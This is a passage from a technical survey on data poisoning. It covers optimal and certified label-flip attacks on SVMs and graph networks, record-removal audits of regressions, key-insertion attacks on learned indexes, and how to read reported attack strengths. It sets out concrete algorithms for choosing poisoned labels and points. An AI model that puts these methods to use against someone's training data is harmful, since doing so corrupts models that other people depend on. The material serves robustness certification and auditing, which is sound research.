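These gradients change during training in a narrow network, but in a very wide one each weight moves so little that the gradients stay almost constant. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel. The kernel depends on the features and the architecture but not on the labels, so flipping labels doesn't change it, and a solver can treat every $Q_{ij}$ as a known number.

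The result is exact only in that limit. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from the infinite network's by at most order $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. This expression is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, but it omits a constant that nobody has worked out, so the bound can't be computed directly, as Sabanayagam and colleagues note. An optimal attack on the infinite network may therefore not be optimal for a particular finite one.

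### Attacking each prediction or all of them

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph using its features and connections. One dataset, a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML, has 1,245 papers, but only 20 have training labels, ten per class. Most of the other graphs also have ten labels per class, and Citeseer has 20.

With a budget of 20%, or four label flips, every test prediction on the Cora-ML graph was vulnerable to some attack. But an attacker has to choose one set of labels for the whole test set. To find the best set, LabelCert adds a binary variable for each test node to indicate whether its prediction has changed, then maximises the number of changed predictions. With 20 labels and 50 test nodes, the program has 110 binary variables.

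The table shows the results for a graph convolutional network, a standard type of graph neural network, averaged over five random seeds.

| Flips allowed, out of 20 labels | Most predictions one poisoned set can change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 44.4% |
| 3 | 53.2% |
| 4 | 56.4% |
| 5 | 56.4% |
| 6 | 58.4% |
| 10 | 91.6% |

The best single set of four flips changes only 56.4% of the predictions, even though four flips chosen for any one node can change that node's prediction. Allowing a fifth flip doesn't raise that share. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other graphs and don't know what causes them.

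Each single-node program took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The program for all 50 nodes took 4.2 hours on average, and in rare cases up to three days.

With only 20 labels, trying every combination of flips is feasible, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe it as infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are 6,196 ways to flip at most four labels, and each retraining gives the predictions for all 50 nodes. At 1,000 retrainings per second, trying them all would take about six seconds, and trying all $2^{20}$ possible labellings would take about 17 minutes. The exact program is more useful when there are more labels. The six-class version of Citeseer has 120, and there are about 57 trillion ways to change exactly six of them. On that dataset, the exact program for a single prediction took 1 to 30 minutes.

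For the seven-class version of Cora-ML, even the single-node program took too long, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxation that lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's classifier. The relaxation took about 20 minutes per node on average. On Citeseer, where they could compare the two methods, the share of test nodes that the model classified correctly and no attack could change was at most 0.6 percentage points lower with the relaxation.

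### Encoding every step of training

LabelCert needs the victim to solve its training problem exactly. Sosnin and colleagues drop this requirement by putting every gradient step into the optimisation problem. For a linear classifier without a bias, trained with the hinge loss, a step on a batch $B_t$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{|B_t|} \sum_{i \in B_t} h_{t,i}\, \tilde y_i \tilde x_i,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the possibly poisoned feature vector and $h_{t,i}$ is 1 if the example is inside the margin at that step, and 0 otherwise. A binary variable represents each $h_{t,i}$. Other binary variables record which examples the attacker has changed and which test examples the final model gets wrong.

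A solver can then choose the poisoned data, and the constraints determine the weights after every step. The full formulation also covers networks with hidden layers, using a binary variable for each hidden unit every time the network processes an example. Because the program contains products of unknowns, such as a weight times a feature, it is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Each poisoned example must take the replaced example's position in the training order, and the optimum is exact only for one training run.

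These programs become large even for small models. The first experiment used two classes from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, with 80 training examples and four features. The victim was a linear SVM trained for four epochs in batches of 20, for 16 steps in total. The hinge loss alone requires 320 binary variables, because training processes each of the 80 examples four times.

Sosnin and colleagues tested ways of making the solver faster in a case where the attacker could replace eight of the flowers with arbitrary points. The solver needs an upper and a lower limit on each test score, and errors in these limits accumulate over the training steps. Computing the limits separately for 20 test examples would require solving 40 extra optimisation problems, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead computed one pair of limits for a region containing the whole test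 set, which requires solving two problems. They also calculated the gradients of clean and substituted examples separately, so that the wide range of possible substitutes didn't loosen the limits for clean data.

Tighter limits improved the solver's bound on the damage but hardly helped it find better attacks. An added local search looked for those by swapping a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retraining the model on many such variants at once, and it passed any improvement to the solver. With both the tighter limits and the local search, the solver proved much sooner that an attack was optimal.

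The second experiment used regression on data from 320 diabetes patients. The attacker could shift up to 50 of the responses by at most 0.5 each and tried to maximise the training loss summed over the whole run. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling down. There are about $10^{59}$ ways to choose 50 patients out of 320, so the solver clearly didn't need a tiny budget here. The structure of the problem helps. With squared error and fixed features, each gradient step is linear in the weights and the responses, so the final weights are a linear function of the responses. Only the objective contains squares. (This objective measures the loss on the poisoned responses, so the attack would raise it somewhat even if the weights stayed the same.)

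The third experiment flipped labels in Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents of points. The victim was a linear classifier with nine polynomial features and 100 training examples. Within the one-hour limit, the solver proved optimality only for budgets below six flips. For larger budgets, it still gave an upper bound on the damage.

There are about 79 million ways to flip at most five of 100 labels, and 1.3 billion ways to flip at most six. Sosnin and colleagues' local search can also prove optimality by trying every combination, but they expect this to work only for about four flips or fewer. On Halfmoons, mixed-integer programming could therefore prove optimality for roughly one more flip than brute force. All three victim models were linear, so the experiments don't show that the method can find optimal attacks on networks with hidden layers.

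### When the multipliers stop reacting

Both of these methods are slow because the trained model reacts to every flip, and the solver has to keep track of the reaction. ScaLabelCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, covers a case where the multipliers don't react at all. They proved that if

$$\sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C} \quad \text{for every training point } i,$$

then $\alpha_i = C$ for every training point, whatever the labels are.

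The proof takes a few lines. In terms of the multipliers, the SVM minimises

$$-\sum_i \alpha_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i\sum_j \tilde y_i \tilde y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

The derivative of the objective with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $\sum_j \tilde y_i \tilde y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} - 1$. Since no multiplier exceeds $C$, this is at most $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}| - 1$, which is zero or negative under the condition. Raising a multiplier therefore never increases the objective, so setting them all to $C$ is optimal. This upper bound is the constant $M_i$ from LabelCert, the furthest point $i$ can get beyond the margin. When $M_i$ is zero or less for every $i$, no point can get beyond the margin, so every point can have the maximum weight $C$.

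For example, an SVM with one weight $w$ and no bias has training points at 1 and 3, both labelled +1, and the attacker wants to change the prediction for a test point at 1. The kernel matrix has rows (1, 3) and (3, 9). The larger row sum is 12, so the theorem applies if $C$ is at most 1/12.

| Labels at 1 and 3 | $w$ with $C=1$ | $w$ with $C=1/12$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| −1, +1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
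| +1, −1 | −1/3 | −1/6 |

With $C=1$, the point at 3 is beyond the margin on the clean data, so its multiplier is 0 and the test point's score comes entirely from the point at 1. But flipping the label at 1 leaves the prediction positive, while flipping the label at 3 changes it. Once its label is wrong, the point at 3 is no longer beyond the margin and starts to affect the model. With $C=1/12$, both multipliers are 1/12 before and after any flip. The point at 3 contributes three times as much as the point at 1, so choosing the point with the larger contribution correctly selects the label at 3 to flip.

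When all the multipliers equal $C$, the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i \tilde y_i Q_{ti}$. Each label contributes a fixed amount, which is positive if the label supports the current prediction, and flipping the label reverses the amount's sign. Suppose four labels contribute 3, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 9. Flipping one label reduces the total by at most 6, to 3, which isn't enough to change the prediction. Flipping both labels that contribute 3 reduces the total to −3, which changes the prediction, so the minimum is two flips.

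The same reasoning works for any number of labels. No set of $k$ flips can reduce the total by more than flipping the $k$ labels with the largest contributions, so flipping labels from the largest contribution down until the prediction changes is optimal. Most of the computation is sorting, which takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps for $n$ labels.

A similar method works for kernel regression, which is ridge regression with a kernel. As in the ridge regression attack where the attacker shifted each response up or down, the prediction is a sum of the labels with fixed coefficients. Flipping a label changes the trained model, but it changes the prediction by the same amount whichever other labels are flipped. The method requires no condition on the penalty, but computing the coefficients requires the kernel values for every pair of training examples, which is 2.5 billion values for 50,000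 examples.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and the cost in accuracy

ScaLabelCert is fast enough to run on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that some test images kept their correct predictions under every attack that flips up to 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total. The number of ways to choose 1,000 of the 50,000 labels has more than 2,100 digits. An earlier method, which trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among them, couldn't guarantee any prediction beyond 500 flipped labels.

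That earlier method assumes that one flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips it takes to change each vote. For an ensemble of kernel regressions with a strong penalty, they could guarantee half of the correct predictions against 219 flips when they divided the data into ten parts, but against only 173 when they divided it into 1,000. In their comparisons, a single model trained on all the data kept more of its predictions than an ensemble did.

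The victim in the CIFAR-10 experiments is much simpler than a typical image classifier. A separate network first turned each image into a list of features. This network was trained without labels, so label flips can't affect it. The attack is on a second, infinitely wide network that takes these features as input. This second network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it is in effect a linear classifier.

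The condition on $C$ also becomes stricter as the training set grows, because each row sum gains more terms. If the kernel values had an average size of 0.5, $C$ could be at most 0.00004 with 50,000 examples. Under such strong regularisation, each example counts towards its own label with a weight that depends only on its similarity to the test point, and training no longer affects that weight. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compare this to a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier.

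They acknowledge that a $C$ this small may not give the best accuracy on clean data. They plot accuracy against $C$ for CIFAR-10 and call the results in the permitted range competitive, but do not state by how many percentage points the restriction lowers accuracy. The theorem does not cover a victim who chooses a larger $C$ for accuracy, so flipping the largest contributions first may not be optimal against that victim.

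### Forcing a particular class

With more than two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues train one classifier per class and predict the class with the highest score. When $C$ is small enough, the predicted class is the one whose training examples have the largest total kernel value with the test point.

An attacker who only wants to change the prediction can find, for each rival class, the fewest flips that put it ahead of the current winner, again by sorting. A third class may end up ahead of both, but the prediction has still changed. The smallest of these numbers is therefore the exact minimum.

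Forcing the prediction to one chosen class is harder, because that class has to beat all the others at once. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call this problem NP-hard but don't give a proof. An example with three classes shows where the difficulty comes from.

The attacker wants class A to have the highest score and may flip four labels. Class A has four training examples, with kernel values of −4, −6, −7 and −3, so its score is −20. Classes B and C each have 19 examples worth 0.5, for a score of 9.5. Relabelling one of A's examples as B raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. A can win only if the attacker relabels all four of its examples and splits them between B and C in two groups with equal sums, because any other split leaves one rival ahead. If the examples worth −4 and −6 go to B, and those worth −7 and −3 go to C, the final scores are 0 for A and −0.5 for each rival.

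With more rivals, the attacker has to divide a list of numbers into several groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete even when the numbers are small. This construction depends on negative kernel values. If none are negative, relabelling an example as the chosen class is always at least as good as any other relabelling, so the attacker doesn't have to divide examples among the rivals.

The ensemble method requires the number of flips needed to make each classifier vote for each class. For more than two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on this number in polynomial time. The resulting bounds for the whole ensemble largely coincided in their experiments.

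### What makes these cases tractable

ScaLabelCert is fast because flips have fixed effects and the attacker has only one prediction to change. Fixed effects aren't enough on their own. Consider a linear SVM with $C=1$, no bias and four training points:

| Training point | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | +1 |
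| Extra point | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 |

Every row of kernel values sums to 1, so the theorem applies and all the multipliers equal 1. There are three test points, one for each edge of a triangle: (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1). Each has a score of $1+1-1=1$. Flipping the label of either vertex of its edge reduces the score to −1, so one flip is enough to change any single prediction.

To change all three predictions with one poisoned set, the attacker has to flip at least one end of every edge. Flipping the extra point's label only raises the scores. This is the vertex cover problem again, and the triangle needs two flips. The same construction works for any network, so finding the fewest flips that change every prediction is NP-hard even when the flips don't change the multipliers. For Naive Bayes, the problem likewise has a fast exact algorithm for one test point but is NP-complete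 for several. Exact methods for removing training examples from a regression also tend to target a single coefficient.

A small budget can also make the problem tractable. If the attacker can flip at most five labels, the number of combinations grows roughly as $n^5$, so brute force takes polynomial time if training does. This holds even if every flip changes the trained model and the attacker targets the whole test set. But brute force is only practical for small datasets. With 50,000 labels, there are about $2.6\times10^{21}$ ways to flip exactly five.

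## How far below the optimum do practical attacks fall?

To measure how far an attack falls below the optimum, we need the optimum itself or a proven bound on it. For label flips, Gupta and colleagues' bounds were mostly too far apart to help, and the exact solvers handle only small problems or strongly regularised models. Better measurements exist for attacks that remove records from a regression, insert keys into a learned index, or raise the victim's own training loss.

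### Removing records to reverse a result

Much of the research on removal comes from people who audit economic studies to check whether a result depends on a handful of records. Finding those records is the same problem a removal attacker has to solve. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of small loans in which dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households led to a statistically significant conclusion of the opposite sign.

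Researchers usually look for the smallest number of records whose removal changes the sign of one coefficient. Any removal that changes the sign gives an upper bound on this number, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

With one feature and no intercept, it is easy to find the minimum number of records to remove to flip the slope's sign. The slope is $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$, so its sign depends only on $\sum x_i y_i$. Each record contributes a fixed amount to that sum, so the attacker removes the largest contributions first. With more features, every removal also changes the other coefficients, so the contributions are no longer fixed.

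Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, relax the problem by letting the attacker remove part of a record. Let $m_i$, between 0 and 1, be the part of record $i$ that remains. The attacker wants the first coefficient to be zero. If $\lambda$ lists the other coefficients and $z_i$ the other features, the training equations become

$$\sum_i m_i\,(z_i\cdot\lambda - y_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

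The products of $m_i$ and $\lambda$ make the problem nonconvex. But for any fixed $\lambda$, the equations are linear in the $m_i$, so a linear program can find the smallest removal. The attacker can therefore search over $d-1$ coefficients, where $d$ is the number of features, instead of subsets of $n$ records.

Moitra and Rohatgi turn this into an exact algorithm that runs in time $n^{O(d^3)}$. That is polynomial when $d$ is fixed but impractical, since $n^{d^3}$ is about $10^{73}$ with 506 records and three features. They also prove that the exponent must grow at least as fast as $d$, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, holds that a standard problem about making logical formulas true takes exponential time in the number of variables. Under it, no exact algorithm runs in time $n^{o(d)}$, which rules out running times such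 as $2^d n^3$.

The hardness result doesn't rule out good approximations. To find an upper limit on the removal needed, Moitra and Rohatgi try many values of $\lambda$ and solve a linear program for each. To find a lower limit, they divide the possible values of $\lambda$ into regions where no record's error changes sign, then bound the removal in each region. Both limits hold for any dataset, though they may be far apart.

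They tested these methods on house values in 506 districts of Greater Boston, using two or three features at a time, and compared them with a greedy search that recomputes every record's influence after each removal. In one regression, on zoning for large plots, number of rooms and access to highways, both approaches reduced the zoning coefficient to zero by removing 38–40 districts, about 8% of the total. The certified lower bound was 22.4 districts, so both removed less than twice the minimum number needed.

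When the only other feature was the crime rate, the greedy search removed 90% of the districts. Moitra and Rohatgi's method removed 27%, and the certified minimum was 8%. The 27% were exactly the districts with any land zoned for large plots, and all of them had low crime.

In that example, removing those districts leaves the zoning feature at zero in every remaining record, so the data no longer determine its coefficient. Under the optimistic convention, the removal counts as a success because zero is one of the possible solutions. An attacker who needs the coefficient to become clearly negative may have to remove other records. But Moitra and Rohatgi also found that greedy search can fail when removals change the spread of the features only moderately, so the failures aren't limited to undetermined coefficients.

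The upper and lower limits were within a factor of two of each other for 116 of the 156 ordered pairs of features. Some results depended on fewer than ten districts, while others held no matter which half of the data was removed.

### When removals hide each other's effects

Some heuristics choose records without retraining. They estimate the effect of removing each record alone and add up the estimates. This can go wrong because influential records can hide one another's effects, which statisticians call masking.

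For example, suppose the victim fits a line through the origin to ten points at (1, −1) and two at (10, 10). The slope is 0.905. Removing one of the two distant points lowers it only to 0.818, because the other still keeps the slope high. The two individual effects add up to a drop of 0.17, which would leave the slope positive, but removing both points changes it to −1.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on artificial datasets in which removing at most 1% of the records reverses the slope:

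| Dataset | Records to remove | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | About 1 | About −1 |
| Small distant group with the same downward trend | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 | −0.99 |
| Main group with almost no spread in the feature | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 | −1.04 |

The best-known approximation, which adds up estimates based on derivatives, failed all three tests. An extreme outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its own error almost vanishes, so the derivative underestimates the effect of removing it. Adding up the exact effects of single removals passed the first test but failed the other two. A global solver with an exact formulation also failed all three, unless it started from the rounded solution of a relaxation. Greedy search passed all three when it measured the effect of every single removal exactly and refitted the line after removing each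 point. It was also the only method that passed every test when Huang and colleagues included real data.

This is more favourable to greedy search than the Boston results, but the tests were easier to pass. Huang and colleagues looked for small sets of records to remove from realistic data, and a method passed if it reversed the sign within the budget. They consider a result that depends on three records out of 10,000 as worrying as one that depends on two, so a method can pass their tests even if it always removes three records where two would be enough.

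### Certificates with hundreds of features

Moitra and Rohatgi's limits become impractical to compute at around four features. Rubinstein and Hopkins developed certificates for much larger regressions in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024). They separate the first-order effect of removing records, which is a sum over those records, from the higher-order effects, and bound both. The running time grows roughly with the square of the number of records and does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

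They applied the method to 14 regressions from three economic studies. These are some of the results:

| Study | Records | Dimensions | Fewest removals found | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and night-time light | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, first regression | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, second regression | 3,769 | 18 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash transfers, sixth regression | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |
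| Health insurance, first outcome | 23,361 | 18 | 257 | 77 |

In the first cash-transfer regression, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the minimum is exactly five removals and the heuristic's attack is optimal. Across all 14 regressions, the heuristic removed at most 3.8 times as many records as the certified lower bound. It could be optimal in all 14, if the gaps are due entirely to loose lower bounds, or it could be removing more than three times as many records as necessary.

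Categorical features make both sides of the comparison less reliable. Rubinstein and Hopkins constructed a regression with a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for about 1% of the records. The sign of the regression's main coefficient doesn't change if any 158 records are removed. A small change to that feature's values in the other records makes the result extremely fragile, but the standard heuristics don't detect the fragility. Removing a whole category can make the remaining data nearly singular, and methods whose output varies smoothly with the data can't distinguish the robust regression from the fragile one.

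### An exact method for one coefficient

If the victim fits a single coefficient, there is a fast way to find the $k$ records whose removal changes it most. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from an exact formula. Let $w$ be the slope on all the data, $r_i = y_i - w x_i$ the error for record $i$, and $w_{-S}$ the slope after removing a set $S$. Then

$$w - w_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}.$$

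A record can matter because it pulls the slope up, which adds to the numerator. It can also matter because it holds the slope in place, so removing it shrinks the denominator and magnifies the effect of the other removals. Greedy search tends to undervalue this second kind of record.

Konrad and Kuschnig give an example in which greedy search misses the best choice. The attacker removes three of five points. Greedy search starts with the point that has the largest effect on its own. The best choice is to remove the three leftmost points, which makes the fitted line flat, although each has a smaller effect individually. Greedy search can't find this set because it never puts a point back.

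The same failure occurs when the attacker removes two of the points (3, 7), (3, 7), (1, 8), (1, −4) and (1, −4), and the victim fits a line through the origin to the other three.

| Removed | Slope | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | |
| (1, 8) | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| One copy of (3, 7) | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 8) and one copy of (3, 7) | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Both copies of (3, 7) | 0 | 2 |

Greedy search removes (1, 8) first and ends with a reduction of 0.82, which is 41% of the optimum.

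Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this with Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximising ratios. It starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible reduction and gives each record the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$. It removes the $k$ records with the highest scores, uses the resulting reduction as the next guess, and stops when the chosen set no longer changes.

With a first guess of 0, the point (1, 8) scores 6, each copy of (3, 7) scores 3, and the other points score −6. The method chooses (1, 8) and one copy of (3, 7), for a reduction of 0.82. With 0.82 as the new guess, (1, 8) scores 6.8 and each copy of (3, 7) scores 10.4, so the method switches to both copies of (3, 7) and gets a reduction of 2. With 2 as the guess, the scores are 8 and 21, so the method chooses the same pair again.

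The final scores also prove that this pair is optimal. Rearranging the formula shows that a set gives a reduction above $\eta$ only if its scores add up to more than $\eta \sum_i x_i^2$, where the sum runs over all the records. Here that threshold is $2\times21=42$, and the two highest scores add up to exactly 42, so no other pair can do better.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of records. In Konrad and Kuschnig's tests, choosing 100,000 records out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds, and the method never needed more than six rounds. It also matched brute force in every small case they tried, with over 10,000 cases for each type of data.

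This doesn't contradict the hardness result, which concerns regressions with a growing number of features. If the victim's model has control variables, Konrad and Kuschnig first subtract the estimated effects of those variables from the data, and they don't re-estimate them after removing records. The answer is exact for a victim who also keeps those estimates fixed. If the victim refits every coefficient, a different set of records may be better to remove.

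They compared the exact method with greedy search on seven trials of small loans. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible change, even when it chose quite different records from the exact method. But in a trial from Mongolia, when used to lower the estimated effect, it missed one switch in the best set and stayed well below the optimum as the budget grew.

### Inserting keys into a learned index

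Greedy search was also the standard attack on learned indexes. The 2022 paper that introduced the attack reported that it matched brute force on every dataset tested, which suggested that greedy insertion might always be optimal. Sato and colleagues disproved this with their list of seven keys, on which greedy insertion falls 7% below the optimum.

Brute force is infeasible for lists of 1,000 keys, so they computed an upper bound instead. The bound relies on the fact that the attacker in this case, unusually, maximises the same error that training minimises, measured on the poisoned data.

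The list 1, 2, 3 shows why this helps. The attacker again adds one number between 0 and 10, but the damage is now the sum of squared errors over all four numbers. Adding 10 moves the estimate to 4, and the squared errors are 9, 4, 1 and 36, for a total of 50. No other number does more damage. If the estimate is held at 4, the three clean numbers contribute 14 whatever the attacker adds, and the added number contributes at most 36, so the total is at most 50. Training finds the estimate with the smallest total, so the total after training can't exceed 50 either.

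In general, letting the attacker respond to a fixed model can only help the attacker:

$$\max_{D'} \min_w L(w; D') \;\le\; \min_w \max_{D'} L(w; D').$$

The two sides are equal in this example, but they don't have to be.

Sato and colleagues apply the exchange to the slope of the regression line and allow the attacker to insert the same key more than once. For a fixed positive slope, the best attack puts all the inserted keys at one existing key or divides them between the first and last keys. The number of cases to check therefore grows only linearly with the length of the poisoned list.

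On lists of 1,000 keys, greedy insertion always achieved at least 80% of the bound and averaged 97%. It fell further short when the keys were spread almost evenly. When Sato and colleagues varied the length of the list, the worst result was 64% of the bound.

Some of this gap comes from the bound, which was up to 9.2% too high in the small cases where the true optimum is known. But greedy insertion was also further from the optimum on the longer lists. An attack using at most three blocks of consecutive keys sometimes produced about 1.16 times as much error as greedy insertion, so greedy insertion achieved no more than about 86% of the optimum in those cases, compared with at least 93.3% in the small ones.

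The three-block attack matched the optimum in all 3,000 small cases, but it isn't always optimal. Sato and colleagues constructed a list where the best two insertions are isolated keys in different places, a combination the three-block attack can't choose.

*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* studies attacks on a regression line that minimises its largest error instead of its mean squared error. Greedy search can fail here too. For the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39, the best pair to insert is 33 and 34, but neither is the best single insertion. Inserting a single block of consecutive keys was provably optimal in 8,994 of 9,000 tests. It never did worse than greedy search and did better in 3,105 tests.

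The gap is much wider for the full index. A PGM-index covers the sorted list with line segments, each of which must predict the positions of its keys to within a fixed error. More segments use more memory, so the attacker tries to create as many as possible. On one dataset of 200 million keys, inserting 10% more keys raised the number of segments from 663 to about 79,800, while the upper bound on the optimum was about 130,000. Across all datasets and budgets, the bound was at most 1.92 times what the attack achieved, so the attack reached at least 52% of the optimum.

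The measured gap between an attack and the optimum depends heavily on how tight the upper bound is. A simple argument shows that each inserted key can add at most one segment. For a dataset of 800 million Amazon keys and a 10% budget, that limits the attack to about 80 million added segments. The tighter bound is 1.23 million, and the attack produced 670,000. Measured against only the simple bound, the same attack would have appeared to achieve less than 1% of what was possible.

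### A bound and an attack from the same calculation

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) had already studied classifiers by exchanging the maximum and minimum. The victim discards outliers, then trains on the rest. The attacker tries to raise the test loss by adding $\epsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones.

They first replace the test loss with the average training loss on the clean data, assuming that the two are close. They then add the loss on the poison points. Since losses are never negative, this can only raise the total. The attacker is now maximising the loss that the victim minimises, so any fixed model $w$ gives an upper bound:

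$$U(w) = \frac1n L(w; D) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F} \ell(w; x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\mathcal F$ is the set of points that the outlier filter lets through. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best choice is to put every poison point at the single place where the loss is highest. This removes the search over combinations of points. For a convex loss, $U$ is also convex in $w$, even if the permitted points are discrete.

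The algorithm starts with some model and finds the permitted point with the highest loss. It adds that point to the attack, adjusts the model to reduce $U$, and repeats until the budget runs out. The smallest value of $U$ it reaches is an upper bound, and the collected points are an attack whose training loss gives a lower bound. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between these bounds is at most the average regret, which measures how much worse the sequence of models did than the best fixed model. For suitable learning methods, the average regret approaches zero as the number of poison points grows.

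That guarantee applies to the total training loss, which can be much larger than the loss on clean data. In the example with 1, 2, 3 and 10, the exact bound on the total is 50, of which 36 comes from the poison and 14 from the clean numbers.

The exchange also fails if the attacker maximises something that training doesn't minimise, such as the error on one chosen test point. Suppose the attacker of the list 1, 2, 3 again wants to move the estimate as far as possible from 2. If the estimate is held at 2, the damage is zero whatever number is added, but adding 10 does damage of 4. Zero isn't a valid bound because training doesn't minimise this damage, so it needn't keep the estimate at 2.

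Steinhardt and colleagues report that the attack often nearly matched the upper bound. They tested an SVM, with a filter that used the true centre of each class, on images of the digits 1 and 7 and on images of dogs and fish. Even with 30% poison, none of the attacks they considered raised the error above 4%, while the certified upper bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more ways to build damaging points that the filter doesn't remove.

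These certificates are approximate because they assume that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes no important clean data. They also require a filter that the attacker can't influence. When the victim estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. With such a filter, the set of permitted points depends on the attack, and the average of two permitted attacks may not be permitted, so the proof that the bounds meet no longer works.

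### A cheap attack on linear classifiers

Without an upper bound, researchers can only compare one attack with another. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether attacks on linear classifiers need bilevel optimisation. Their method places a poison point where examples of one class are most concentrated and gives it another class's label. It builds the point as a weighted combination of a few real examples and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on an estimate of the first class's density. It never retrains the victim model and doesn't need the training set.

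They compared it with gradient attacks on the bilevel program, using linear SVMs and logistic regression. The classifiers were trained on pairs of handwritten digits, with 400 training images, and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300. The faster method lowered test accuracy by about as much as the bilevel attacks, and by more in some cases where the victim model was weakly regularised.

This is good evidence that an attacker can skip the bilevel calculation in these settings, but it doesn't show that the resulting attack is near the optimum. Cinà and colleagues plotted both objectives for a dataset with two features, and the best position under their method's objective is far from the one that maximises the validation loss. The gradient attacks on images may have been much weaker than the best possible attack, which would make them easy to match. Very different sets of poison points may also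 do similar damage once there are enough of them.

An upper bound could help separate these explanations. The attacks keep every pixel within a fixed range, which is the kind of constraint that Steinhardt and colleagues can handle. But their bound would include the loss on the poison points, so it might be too loose to decide between the explanations.

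## What does a reported attack strength prove?

Suppose researchers poison 3% of a training set, retrain the model and see its accuracy fall from 95% to 85%. The most damaging attack that poisons 3% of the set must then lower accuracy by at least 10 points, but it could lower it by 11 or by 60. Similarly, if 20 label flips change a prediction, the smallest number of flips that would change it is at most 20, but it might be two.

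A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail. If one set of 20 flips leaves the prediction unchanged, a different set of five might still change it. Proving an upper limit on the damage requires a certificate, which covers every attack within the budget.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a certificate for the same victim and budget gives an upper bound. If a certificate guarantees at least 70% accuracy in this example, the most damaging attack lowers accuracy by 10 to 25 points. Better attacks and tighter proofs narrow this range. For the label flips, a proof that seven flips are never enough would put the minimum number needed between 8 and 20.

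A global solver supplies both the strength of an attack it has found and an upper limit on the strength of any allowed attack. Sosnin and colleagues note that every feasible solution of their mixed-integer program is a valid attack and every bound the solver computes is a certificate. Both remain valid if time runs out before the two numbers match. Researchers can also start the solver from an attack they found by another method.

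### When an attack isn't even a lower bound

The 10-point figure is a lower bound only if the researchers trained the real victim on data that the attacker could have submitted.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails. The filter's features are word counts, which must be whole numbers, but the attacks optimise fractional counts and then round them at random. A count of 0.01 becomes 1 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise 0. This keeps the average the same, but rounding up the count of a heavily weighted word can make a poisoned email so unusual that a defence removes it. The damage from the fractional emails is therefore not a lower bound on what real emails can do, and the attacker has to measure the damage by retraining the filter on the rounded emails. An attack optimised on a smoothed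 loss also has to be checked by retraining.

Choosing the most favourable of several trained models also breaks the rule. Suppose the poison has no effect, but accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The worst of 20 runs will then be about 1.9 points below the average, and a careless researcher would credit that drop to the attack. An attacker may try 20 poisoned datasets and keep the best, but can't usually choose the victim's seed. Researchers should therefore retrain on the chosen dataset with new seeds.

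The victim may also train differently than the attacker expected. Koh and colleagues optimised their attacks for one penalty strength and tested them on a victim with a penalty one tenth as strong. One attack still caused 22% error, but the error from another fell below 10%. When the victim made a single pass through the data or used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, the attacks still worked against most defences, but a filter that removes high-loss examples greatly reduced the damage.

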